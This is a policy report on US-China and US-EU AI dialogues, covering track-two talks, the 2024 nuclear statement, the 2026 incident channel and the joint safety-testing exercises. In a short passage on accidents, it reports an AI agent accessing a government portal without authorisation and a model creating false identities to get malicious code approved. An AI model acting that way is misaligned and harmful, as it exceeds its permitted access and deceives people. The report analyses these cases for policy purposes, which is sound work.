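Dalia Dassa Kaye's *Talking to the Enemy* (2007) is a RAND study of many unofficial security dialogues in the Middle East and South Asia. It finds that the dialogues mainly affected the people who attended, and rarely led to dramatic changes in policy or resolved a long-standing conflict.

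Kaye describes three stages by which unofficial dialogues influence policy, which need not happen in order. In socialization, a small group of influential people learn new ideas about security. In filtering, the ideas spread to parliaments, the press and the wider public. In policy adjustment, governments change what they do. About 750 people, some 200 of them military, took part in Middle Eastern dialogues during the 1990s, and many came to share a common vocabulary. Filtering mostly failed there because it was dangerous to publicly support cooperation with Israel. Even so, ideas from the talks influenced parts of the peace treaty between Israel and Jordan.

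South Asian dialogues had more influence on policy. India and Pakistan officially adopted several measures that participants had discussed first, including advance notice of ballistic missile tests. A plan for a gas pipeline from Iran through Pakistan to India also moved from unofficial to official talks. In another case, Indian policymakers who had attended workshops repackaged outsiders' ideas as an Indian initiative. Kaye thinks such adaptation is crucial, because people resist ideas that look like a favour to foreigners. It also makes the dialogues' influence hard to document, since a government that adopts an idea this way has good reason to hide its origin.

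The study also lists failures. Some participants came to think worse of the adversary. Others changed their minds but had no influence at home, and ideas reached officials only through informal contacts. Talks were also hardest to hold when tension was high, which is when they might have been most useful. This can mislead anyone judging the talks, because they will tend to coincide with better relations even if they do nothing to improve them.

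### The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue and its glossary

The longest-running unofficial talks on AI between the United States and China began in October 2019. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, had approached Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister who chaired a security centre at Tsinghua University. By early 2025 the two institutions had held 12 rounds, in third countries or online. The Minderoo Foundation, set up by the Australian businessman Andrew Forrest, helped pay for them. Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's top policy official under President Biden, later led the American delegation.

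Participants explained their methods at a public Brookings event, *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025). They published nothing for the first few years so that people could speak freely. Before early rounds, each side wrote memos on how it understood particular subjects, including how AI systems fail. Chris Meserole, who helped start the talks, thought the memos on failures were the most useful. Those memos countered the fear, which Sheehan also describes, that the rival would neglect safeguards.

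The delegations also worked through imaginary crises. Jacquelyn Schneider, who designs war games at Stanford's Hoover Institution, wrote cases in which an AI-enabled weapon caused an accident and nobody could tell which country the weapon belonged to. In later games Americans and Chinese played on the same team. Each side sometimes chose the scenario, and Schneider found that the differences between their choices showed what each feared most.

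The main published result is a pair of glossaries. The American one, Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), appeared in August 2024, and the American team added nine terms in March 2025 and another in January 2026. Each side wrote its own definitions, so readers can see where they differ. For example, Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) divides weapons into offensive and defensive ones, while the American entry on weapons does not. The two sides proposed 20 terms about risk at the Munich round in February 2025 and defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025).

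The American definition of "existential risk" shows why defining terms is useful. It means the risk of an event that would permanently harm at least 20 percent of the world's people, or make at least half of the world's infrastructure or livable environment immediately unusable. Many readers would assume that the term meant extinction, so two delegations could argue about existential risk without noticing that they meant different events.

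China Focus calls the glossary more precise than anything the American government has produced on AI terms, and regrets that no mechanism passes it on to the American standards agency. But much of the American glossary quotes Pentagon documents, so the dialogue mostly took its American definitions from the government. This helps Chinese readers understand American policy, but is no sign that the talks influenced it. Members of the delegations have also written publicly about military AI, as Sisson did in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*.

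### Did these talks prepare the 2024 nuclear statement?

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. At the Brookings event two months later, Kahl said that participants in the unofficial talks had agreed on human control of nuclear launches, and that the organisers were proud the presidents had endorsed it. Forrest went further and said the progress came from the publication of the glossary.

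Forrest's version is hard to believe. The two teams published their glossaries less than three months before the presidents met, and a list of definitions gives neither leader a reason to accept a rule about nuclear weapons. Kahl's version is more careful and may well be right, because Chinese experts had years to consider the principle in private before their government had to take a position, and people as well connected as Fu Ying could have passed it on.

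Still, Kahl's account shows only that the experts agreed and that the presidents later did too, without a briefing or draft that connects the two agreements. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from AI Safety in China, a newsletter on Chinese AI policy, instead attributes the presidents' agreement to the official talks of May 2024. The United States had already adopted the principle for its own forces in 2022, while Kahl was at the Pentagon, so the American position in the unofficial dialogue could have come from the government. Researchers still need to explain why China agreed, which would require testimony from Chinese officials or papers from their side of the negotiation. At most, the current evidence suggests that the unofficial talks may have made a simple principle familiar to people in Beijing.

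### Scientists' red lines and a Track 1.5 meeting

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together well-known AI scientists rather than security experts. China Focus counts five meetings between October 2023 and early 2026, in Britain, China and Italy. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed on five red lines for AI systems, including copying themselves without human approval and helping to develop weapons of mass destruction. A meeting in Shanghai in July 2025 dealt with deception by AI systems. Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, who have both won the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, took part.

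These meetings have produced the clearest joint statements of any unofficial AI talks, and the statements show that leading scientists in both countries take loss of control seriously. A China Focus essay points out that some participants also advise their governments. They can therefore brief officials, but the essay does not cite a briefing that changed a policy.

Officials took part in the third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue, in Beijing on 25 August 2026. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) lists Chinese government agencies, local authorities and think tanks among those present, and names the Asia Society on the American side. The agenda covered AI, political trust, trade and other technologies. The report came out as the meeting began, so it describes plans rather than results. The two presidents had already agreed in May to hold official AI talks,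 so the meeting cannot have caused that decision, but it could have influenced what the officials went on to discuss.

The incident channel is a more plausible case of governments adopting an idea from the dialogues. Xiao Qian, the Tsinghua centre's deputy director and a member of the Brookings dialogue from the start, proposed one in May 2026. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that, after Xi's visit to Washington in late September, the Chinese foreign ministry said the two governments had agreed to set one up. This sequence is consistent with the dialogue having influenced the agreement, but the idea may have come from elsewhere, since the OpenAI and Berkeley workshop had already suggested hotlines in 2023 and officials have known about them since the Cold War.

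### Whether to believe the participants

Most of what outsiders know about the AI dialogues comes from the people who join and run them. Those who join usually already think that talking is worthwhile. Xiao says one reason the Brookings talks survived is that both teams believed the subject was extremely important. Agreement among such people is a poor guide to what their governments would accept. Kaye suggests inviting some people who are hostile at first, because they may later hold important posts, though she knows that a few will leave more hostile. The 1988 experiment gives some reason to think this can work. The governments sent nuclear weapons designers, not disarmament campaigners, and Evgeny Avrorin, a Soviet participant, recalled that the two sides still came to trust each other.

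Critics also suspect that Chinese experts can say only what the state allows. The Soviet government similarly tried to direct its delegation in the early years of the Pugwash conferences, which it hoped to use for propaganda. But its close attention also gave American ideas one way to reach the leadership. American delegates can reasonably expect a Chinese expert whom the state trusts to carry an argument to Beijing, but they should not treat that expert's assurances about Chinese laboratories as independent confirmation of the government's. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, made a related point in October 2026, saying that official talks matter because they show approval from the top in China.

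Delegates are more convincing when they disagree with their compatriots in front of foreigners, as the Soviet scientist and the military official did in 1967. Chinese experts disagree in print about AI. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University warns that China will not passively accept rules defined by the United States alone, while Xiao emphasises narrow technical exchange more. They all favour dialogue, however, so it is unclear from the public debate how strong the opponents of dialogue in Beijing are.

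Organisers have a further incentive to report success, because they need donors and permission to continue. They are sometimes candid anyway, as when Xiao told the Brookings audience that tension between the two countries had limited progress and that each new round of sanctions made the talks harder. Because the talks are confidential, almost no one except the organisers can describe what happened. After a delay long enough to protect the writers, the organisers could let an outside researcher compare the memos both sides wrote before the early rounds with what the same people wrote later. This would at least show whether anyone had changed their mind. To learn whether any such change mattered, the researcher would have to interview the officials whom the participants briefed.

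## The official US-China channel, 2023 to 2026

The US and Chinese governments are publicly known to have held two rounds of talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024 and in New York in September 2026. Their presidents have also discussed AI at five meetings since November 2023. The two sides have so far agreed in writing on a principle about nuclear weapons, on further talks and on setting up an incident channel.

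### Geneva and its mismatched delegations

In November 2023, Presidents Biden and Xi met near San Francisco and agreed that their governments should talk about AI. Delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, an article in Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, calls the Geneva meeting the first formal government exchange on AI between the two countries and describes it as preparatory.

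The delegations did not agree on a joint statement, project or rules, and each government published its own account. American officials said they had raised the misuse of AI, including by China. Chinese officials objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. The delegates also discussed how AI could contribute to economic and social progress, according to a Radio China report carried by the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. They differed over who should write the rules. China wanted the UN to have the central role, which the Americans did not endorse. They spoke of building "global consensus" instead.

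The two governments had also sent different kinds of officials. The Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led China's delegation, instead of the officials who usually negotiate on AI governance. The science and industry ministries, the economic planning agency and the internet regulator supported it. The National Security Council and the State Department led the US delegation, which included senior officials who worked on AI safety and critical technologies. Geopolitechs infers that Beijing wanted the talks to steady the whole relationship, as climate talks once had, while Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risk.

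Sending diplomats and sending AI specialists are both defensible choices. A Chinese diplomat who deals with the United States every day knows what Beijing will accept and has a reason to keep the talks going when they stall on one subject. But that diplomat probably cannot explain how a Chinese laboratory decides that a model is safe to release, which Americans would need to know to judge whether the laboratory takes the risk seriously. American AI specialists could explain their own side's testing, but presumably had no power to settle a complaint about chips. A mixed delegation, like those in the nuclear testing talks of 1987, seems the obvious remedy.

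Biden and Xi reached one substantive agreement. At their last meeting, in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. According to Geopolitechs, this was the first time the two countries' leaders had formally stated the principle. The agreement covers only the decision to launch and not, for example, a false warning of incoming missiles from an AI system. It also includes no way to check compliance.

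### The pause and the Beijing agreement

Officials did not hold another round until 28 months after Geneva. Many people expected Donald Trump to restart the dialogue when he returned to office in January 2025. According to Geopolitechs, his administration was lukewarm about it, and the two governments negotiated mostly about chip exports and computing power.

Trump's visit to Beijing in mid-May 2026 was the first to China by an American president since 2017, according to the White House's May *Fact Sheet* (2026). Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the Chinese foreign ministry announced on 19 May that the two presidents had agreed to hold government talks on AI. The White House had not yet formally announced the agreement, but Trump and his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had both discussed it on television.

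Bessent told CNBC that the United States and China would set up a protocol on best practices to keep the most powerful models away from non-state groups. According to the Greek site Insider, he also said that such talks were possible because the United States was ahead, and he doubted they would be happening if China had the lead. Trump was more hesitant, telling Fox News that he wanted some guardrails but that it was hard to put them up while the two countries were competing.

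The two men seem to have had different things in mind. A leading state can exchange advice on keeping models away from terrorists without giving up much, but limiting its own development would reduce its lead. The Americans were therefore offering information sharing far more than mutual restraint. Even that offer was vague, and *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a Stanford DigiChina forum, found uncertain promise in the new channels.

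### How AI joined the trade talks

The new dialogue began within trade negotiations on 20 September 2026, when Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, spent several hours at JPMorgan's New York headquarters discussing AI, tariffs and critical minerals. They met again in Washington three days later. China's commerce ministry counted the talks as the eighth round of trade consultations and the first to include an AI dialogue, according to World Journal's *美中經貿磋商達多項共識 就AI首次對話*.

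Bessent said the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other about AI incidents that affect national security. The American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the AI discussion had not touched on export controls. Taiwan's UDN reported both remarks in *透露與何立峰會談「非常成功」 貝森特：美中建立AI對話機制*. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), said little more than that the teams had discussed AI. A week later, China's commerce ministry said that Bessent and He would run the AI dialogue as heads of the trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*.

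In May, analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai had judged this arrangement practical because the trade teams met relatively often and had a stable way to reach each other. The Geneva dialogue had no such routine and lapsed after one round. Bessent and He also have more authority than the officials who ran the Geneva talks. As a vice premier, He outranks the Chinese ministries that sent officials to Geneva, and Bessent works on both AI and trade when he travels with Trump to meet Xi.

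The arrangement's weakness is a lack of technical expertise. The Treasury does not test AI models, and CAISI, which does, belongs to the Commerce Department. If Bessent and He bring only their trade teams, the talks could be less technical than those in Geneva. Yet in a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would mean sharing test methods, which requires specialists and is a much higher grade of cooperation than exchanging public documents. The two teams were still discussing whom to send when UDN reported on their preparations that month.

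Linking AI to trade gives both governments a reason to keep attending, because each wants something from the wider talks. In September, Chinese state companies were buying American soybeans while negotiators discussed extending a trade truce due to expire on 10 November. Washington reportedly offered six more months, and Beijing wanted the truce to last until Trump leaves office. They settled on two months, to 10 January 2027. If the truce collapses then, the AI talks could stop for reasons unrelated to AI. A negotiator may also be tempted to overlook a broken promise on AI in return for a large purchase of gas.

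The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* quotes George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, who suggests starting with something relatively easy, such as farm trade, because visible results can build trust. Early success may well improve the mood, but keeping a promise to buy soybeans is very weak evidence that a government would report a dangerous failure in one of its own AI models.

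### The two September texts, line by line

Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House released its September *Fact Sheet* (2026) late on the last evening, and the Chinese government published its own list of results the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints their AI passages together. The passages are nearly identical and were evidently negotiated together.

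| Point | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| The technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | "AI" |
| The dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on "the establishment" of it |
| Its purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| The next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| The incident channel | Both agreed to set one up for "SI incidents" | Both agreed to set one up for "AI incidents" |

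The White House said that Trump and Xi had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Trump prefers the new term because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. Beijing has neither confirmed nor denied the agreement. Its foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and Chinese officials still say "AI".

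The difference is harmless as long as everyone treats the two terms as synonyms, as American officials currently do. But most researchers use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than any human, so a later official who took the American text literally could argue that a failure in an ordinary model was not an "SI incident" and did not have to be reported.

"By November" is also ambiguous. The Russian state outlet Sputnik translated it into Chinese as "before November". China's commerce ministry later gave the deadline as the end of November, which fits the Chinese text better than the American one. The difference between "established" and "agreed on the establishment" is probably unimportant, since the ministry said the first session had already taken place.

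Neither passage names the people in charge, mentions model testing, specifies how often the two sides will meet or defines an incident. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) both noted the missing definition immediately. Short texts are easier to agree on, and two governments that had not held a round for more than two years could hardly have settled such details in a few days. But outsiders can easily check only one promise in the two passages, the date of the next exchange.

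The old disagreement about the UN came back within days. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control". On 28 September a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, quoted in Japanese by Xinhua, said China was willing to keep talking to Washington and stressed the UN's central role. The two governments can exchange test methods without settling this disagreement, but it will matter if they try to make an agreed method an international standard.

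### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again for about an hour on 19 November 2026, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had made an important agreement about military AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes the interview at length. The Chinese readout gives a different account of the meeting.

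| | Bessent's interview, 20 November | Chinese readout, 19 November |
|---|---|---|
| Whose position | Both presidents agreed | Xi urged both countries |
| What it covers | Military decisions and operations | AI in general |
| What humans must do | Be "involved" | Keep AI under their control |
| Form | Spoken, on television | Written and published |

Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that the two sides "agreed" to draw up an action plan for a stable relationship, but the readout attributes the statement on AI to Xi alone. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), he called for more communication to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, and did not mention armed forces. 24 Chasa relayed another Chinese account, in which Trump favoured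 wider cooperation on AI, farm products and energy. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no written statement from either side that contained the military agreement.

The public evidence that China made a military commitment comes from one American official, Bessent, describing a private conversation between the presidents. The 2024 nuclear statement is much better documented. Bessent may still be right about what was said. Xi's public sentence is consistent with Bessent's account, and a leader who wants all AI under human control would presumably include weapons.

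Bessent also described the agreement in three different ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and finally that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The first version would cover a drone choosing a target, while the third would let a general order an attack and leave every later choice to machines. Even the first version is weak, because an officer who has five seconds to approve a computer's recommendation would count as involved.

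TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained which operations count as major or how anyone would monitor compliance. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that unless governments define which decisions must stay in human hands, commanders under the pressure of war could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. He added that China's armed forces want AI partly to decide faster than their opponents, which gives them a reason to keep the human's part short.

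### The round planned for 27 November

The next official round was due on 27 November, eight days after the Shenzhen meeting. UDN reported that both sides had confirmed the date and that their teams were preparing the agenda in person and online. As of 5 December, neither government appears to have published an account of that round, and there is no clear public evidence that it took place.

Officials could have met quietly or moved the date, but both governments had publicised the September round within a day. Ámbito's *China y EEUU avanzan en negociaciones por el comercio agrícola* reports that the new farm trade group met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, and that the Chinese commerce ministry announced the meeting the day after it ended. The two governments' silence about the AI round is therefore a mild sign that it did not go ahead as planned. If it did not, they missed the only dated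 promise in their September texts, although a delay of a few weeks would matter little after a 28-month pause.

The G20 summit takes place on 14 and 15 December at Trump's golf resort near Miami, according to Enikos' *G20*, a Greek report that cites the Associated Press. Trump and Xi expect to meet there for the fourth time this year. They could announce a new date for the AI round or confirm in writing what Bessent said about Shenzhen. Their armed forces have meanwhile continued separate talks on avoiding accidents, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

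### Chip controls and copied models

On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips. The new rules also cover chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies had been able to rent computing power they could not buy. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected. The meeting still went ahead, so keeping chip restrictions separate from the dialogue worked, at least between the two leaders.

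There are good reasons to keep AI safety talks separate from chip controls. Doing so rules out the bargain Sheehan warns against, in which China would make safety promises in exchange for looser controls. Chinese laboratories have their own reasons to test dangerous models properly, whatever chips they can buy. Bessent is also poorly placed to negotiate over the controls, because the Commerce Department is responsible for them. He had publicly disagreed with the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, over chip restrictions, though in November he played this down and said that everyone was following the president's instructions.

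The argument against excluding chip export controls is that Beijing may send less senior officials, or none, if it cannot raise its main complaint. Chinese officials raised the controls in Geneva, and in May the Fudan analysts expected the new dialogue to cover them because trade officials would run it, though Greer's remark in September suggests the analysts were wrong.

The controls could also hinder technical work. If the two sides agreed to test a model together on rented computers in Singapore, any Chinese specialists who had to log in to advanced American chips might need a special exemption under the November rules. A laboratory that is short of computing power may spend less of it on safety tests. American officials could address both problems without loosening the controls in general, for example by licensing a small cluster for joint tests only.

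Chips may be worth less as a bargaining tool than either side assumes. Bessent said Chinese buyers had ordered few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chips China can buy under licence, because China was trying to build its own. He thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind.

American companies also accuse Chinese companies of copying their models by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, had done this. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to distill its Claude models. These accusations are not evidence that the Chinese government ordered the copying.

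The accusations of copying affect what testers can safely share. General advice on how to design a test contains nothing to distil, but a large set of test questions with a leading model's answers is what a copier wants. American officials who believe the accusations will therefore probably resist sharing more than methods, even if the first exchanges go well. The September texts do not mention copying, so the dialogue has no agreed way for the Americans to complain about it or for the Chinese to respond.

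### Why people support or distrust the talks

Before the September summit, each government suspected that warnings about AI served the other's interests. Trump had called fears of human extinction a "sick conspiracy" to help China win the race, according to ChinaTechNews. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI development to slow down, Chinese officials and state media dismissed this as fearmongering designed to help the United States.

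Recent accidents gave supporters of the talks a more concrete argument. In June an OpenAI agent accessed an Australian government portal without authorisation. In August it emerged that an Anthropic model had created false identities and tried to persuade real people to approve malicious code. Either event could have looked like espionage if the model had been Chinese and the target American. Bessent similarly says the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He does not think it requires friendship, and told the same audience to have no illusions about how far the two countries differ.

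American sceptics have different worries. Trump has said he is reluctant to add guardrails because he wants to preserve the American lead. Kratsios fears that talks will grow into international regulation. So far he has little to object to, because neither September text sets rules for developing AI. Bessent himself says that Chinese models are being used in cyberattacks and that the best defence is for American laboratories to stay ahead.

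Others in Washington want to widen the lead first and consider slowing down afterwards. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked several people who held this view how large a lead would be enough, and none had a clear answer. Chinese models have stayed months behind American ones on general benchmarks, yet each new sign of Chinese progress revives the fear of losing. Qian concludes that the problem is more psychological than technical. This is persuasive about slowing development, since a condition that nobody can state cannot be met. The problem is less of an obstacle to the present dialogue, because exchanging test methods or reporting an accident barely reduces the American lead.

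Chinese analysts who speak publicly support the dialogue and mostly want Washington to change its behaviour outside it. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University thinks the Republican losses in the November elections have not changed Trump's approach to China, and wants working teams to carry out what the presidents have already agreed. A commentary in the state outlet China Economic Net describes the dialogue as a regular platform that can reduce misjudgement, and argues that technology barriers raise costs for everyone. Xi made a similar point at the White House in September, saying the two countries should develop their strengths instead of guarding against each other.

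He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, names the November chip rules as a new source of friction and says the United States needs to take concrete steps to undo the damage. Greer said in September that export controls had not come up, and the Commerce Department has tightened them since. Chinese supporters of the dialogue therefore cannot yet point to any progress it has made on their most frequent complaint.

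## US-EU channels and cooperation among allies

The US and the EU compete for customers and disagree about how tightly the law should control AI companies. But most EU countries are American allies in NATO, so fear of attack is rarely the reason the two sides fail to cooperate on AI. Their record therefore helps separate the problems caused by military rivalry from those that arise in any technical work between governments. The comparison with US-China cooperation is imperfect because the EU has few companies near the frontier and mostly wants to understand and regulate American models, while China builds competing ones.

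### What the Trade and Technology Council delivered

The United States and the EU set up the Trade and Technology Council in 2021 to coordinate policy on trade and new technology. Ministers met six times, most recently in Leuven, Belgium, on 4 and 5 April 2024. By then the council had a joint roadmap on ways to evaluate AI and manage its risks, a list of shared terms and an arrangement for joint research. The White House's *U.S.-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2024) describes how far each had progressed.

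| Work | Position in April 2024 | Kind of result |
|---|---|---|
| AI roadmap | Both sides expected to make progress in carrying it out | Plan |
| Shared AI terms | Joint definitions, published and then revised after consultation | Finished work |
| Joint AI research | Working groups had defined milestones on extreme weather, energy, emergency response and reconstruction | Plan |
| Dialogue between the EU AI Office and the American AI safety institute | Leaders had briefed each other and promised a regular exchange | Announcement |
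| Early warning of chip shortages | Officials had used it to monitor the gallium and germanium markets | Working practice |

Such results are easy to overstate. A European Commission factsheet (2024) lists the dialogue between the two AI bodies as "established", but the joint statement from the same meeting says only that they had committed to establishing it.

The most solid result on AI is the glossary, in which the Americans and Europeans agreed on common definitions. In the Brookings-Tsinghua talks, each side published its own. Common definitions are more useful for writing a test together, but separate ones are probably better for finding out where two sides misunderstand each other, so rivals may not lose much by publishing only separate definitions.

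The US and EU set up a task force on quantum technology, but before it could launch joint projects, even these allies had to negotiate how open their research programmes would be to each other and who would own the results.

*Trade & Technology Council Aims at AI*, in the trade newsletter WTTL, judged that the Leuven meeting emphasized common interests and played down old disagreements. Asked whether the council was effective, US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo pointed to how much less the US and EU had worked together on technology three years earlier. That comparison cannot isolate the council's effect, because Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine also brought the two sides closer during those years.

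No ministerial meeting has followed the one in Leuven. The European Commission's *EU-US Trade and Technology Council* page ends its timeline there and still lists Antony Blinken and Margrethe Vestager among the co-chairs, although both have left office. Neither side seems to have formally dissolved the council, but as of 2026 it no longer functions as a political forum. Its definitions are still available for anyone to use.

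### The AI Office and its American counterpart

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the rules for general-purpose models in the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. CAISI, the American institute, tests models but cannot fine anyone. At Leuven, the two promised a dialogue on benchmarks, potential risks and future trends. Their different roles complicate that dialogue, because an American company that lets CAISI test an unreleased model may not want the results to reach a regulator.

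The best-documented technical contact since then is indirect. According to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025), the AI Office was one of three institutes that ran hacking tests in July 2025 on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with software tools. The United States did not take part, but the testers used code published by the US center CAISI for one of the two sets of tests.

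American priorities have also changed. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which in 2026 dropped "Safety" from the name of its AI consortium, a group of outside organisations that help it develop standards. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members* reports that one of the group's aims is now to foster the use of American AI. The consortium still works on measurement and on chemical and biological security, so European specialists have counterparts there, but the EU has no reason to share the aim of promoting American AI.

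### Three joint tests

The AI Office and CAISI both belong to an international network of AI safety institutes, which has published three joint testing exercises.

| | Late 2024 | Early 2025 | Mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Unnamed |
| Languages | 14, in one of three tests | 10 | 9, in the fraud and data-leak tests |
| Who ran the main tests | United States, Britain, Singapore | Singapore; Britain for hacking | Singapore; Britain, the EU AI Office and Australia for hacking |
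| American part | Joint leader | Comments on the hacking analysis | None |

In a deliberately easy first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes gave the same open-weight model the same school mathematics problems. Singapore's score was 89.9 percent, while the American score was 96.4 percent. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* explains that the institutes found the cause by sharing their code and the model's logged answers and reviewing them together. They had set different limits on the length of answers and used different rules for extracting the final answer from the text. After the correction, Singapore's score was 96.2 percent. If the United States and China had found such a gap, each might well have suspected the other of rigging the result.

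The second test in that exercise measured reading comprehension and included questions that the text did not answer. The testers used the F1 score,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P (precision) is the share of the model's answer that is correct and R (recall) is the share of the correct answer that the model gives. The Americans got 82.7, Singapore 77.5 and Britain 73.3. This time there was no error to fix. The Americans had spent longer improving their instructions and had told the model to reason step by step, so much of the gap reflected their skill at elicitation. Allies can discuss that freely when the subject is reading comprehension. If two rivals found the same gap in a test of hacking skill, the higher scorer could explain it only by giving its technique away.

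Singapore led the second exercise, which tested whether safeguards hold up in different languages. Other institutes helped translate more than 6,000 prompts and checked the answers. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that, of the two models tested, one gave acceptable answers 85.1 percent of the time on average and the other 73.7 percent. Results in most languages were slightly worse than in English. A third model also graded the answers, and in Japanese it disagreed with the human graders 18.9 percent of the time. These disagreements often arose when the tested model gave a warning followed by harmful advice, and the grading model accepted the answer because of the warning.

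Differences in law and culture also caused problems. Canada's institute, which handled Cantonese, pointed out that a prompt about misusing *The Waste Land* was not a valid test under Canadian law because T. S. Eliot's copyright had expired there in 2016. Such disagreements would presumably be more common between the United States and China, whose laws on what a model may say differ much more.

The third exercise tested agents. On tasks involving fraud and leaks of personal information, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, found that one model behaved safely about 46 percent of the time and the other 23 percent. The two automated graders disagreed with people on between 15 and 41 percent of tasks, depending on the grader and the language. Each model had only 156 tasks in each language. For a score of 46 percent, the usual 95 percent margin of error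 is

1.96 × √(0.46 × 0.54 / 156) ≈ 0.08,

or 8 percentage points either way, even before counting translation mistakes. Small differences between languages therefore mean little.

A model can also score well on safety because it lacks the ability to complete harmful tasks. On tasks involving sensitive information, the weaker model seemed about 8 points safer in Farsi than in English. The Canadian testers concluded that it was failing to carry out malicious instructions rather than refusing them, and they expect models to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable. A government could similarly misread a rival's good score as proof of good safeguards.

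The hacking tests had more ordinary faults. Problems with the test computers may have affected 13 percent of one model's failed attempts and 40 percent of the other's. One task gave the wrong file name, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. The published findings are also inconsistent. The detailed results show that Model E got worse when the testers made its output more random, but the closing summary attributes this to Model F. Both models are openly available, but the testers did not name them, so outsiders cannot easily rerun the test to check.

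The institutes disclosed less each time. They first named one model and published its scores, then named two models without saying which score belonged to which, and finally named none. Their published work therefore ranks with test methods on the ladder of access, below findings about named models.

### Who ran the models

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, used published records to identify what each institute did. In every exercise, the leaders ran the models and built the tools to analyse the results. Kenya wrote ten tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them. Canada did not run a model in any exercise either, so a country's wealth does not fully explain the division of work. These findings depend on what the institutes chose to write down, and the records do not show whether Canada and Kenya wanted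 a larger role.

Adan and colleagues worry that institutes cannot test independently if they only supply tasks and translations. This would be an immediate obstacle between rivals, because Beijing would be unlikely to accept scores from an American computer after contributing only the Chinese translations. Each side would have to run every test itself. That costs more, but the first exercise suggests it is also better science, since the three institutes noticed their mistakes only because they had all run the same test.

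### The network in 2026

In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), and Britain took over as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. UK AISI (2026) gives the same list, so the United States has remained a member even though it did not take part in the third exercise. Adan and colleagues found no joint test published since then.

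The network has moved on to written guidance. In July 2026 NAAIMES (2026) issued a document on automated evaluations, in which software, often another model, grades the answers. The document is for independent testers who are starting out, and it covers the method's uses and limitations. The subject was a sensible choice because automated graders had disagreed with people in two earlier exercises.

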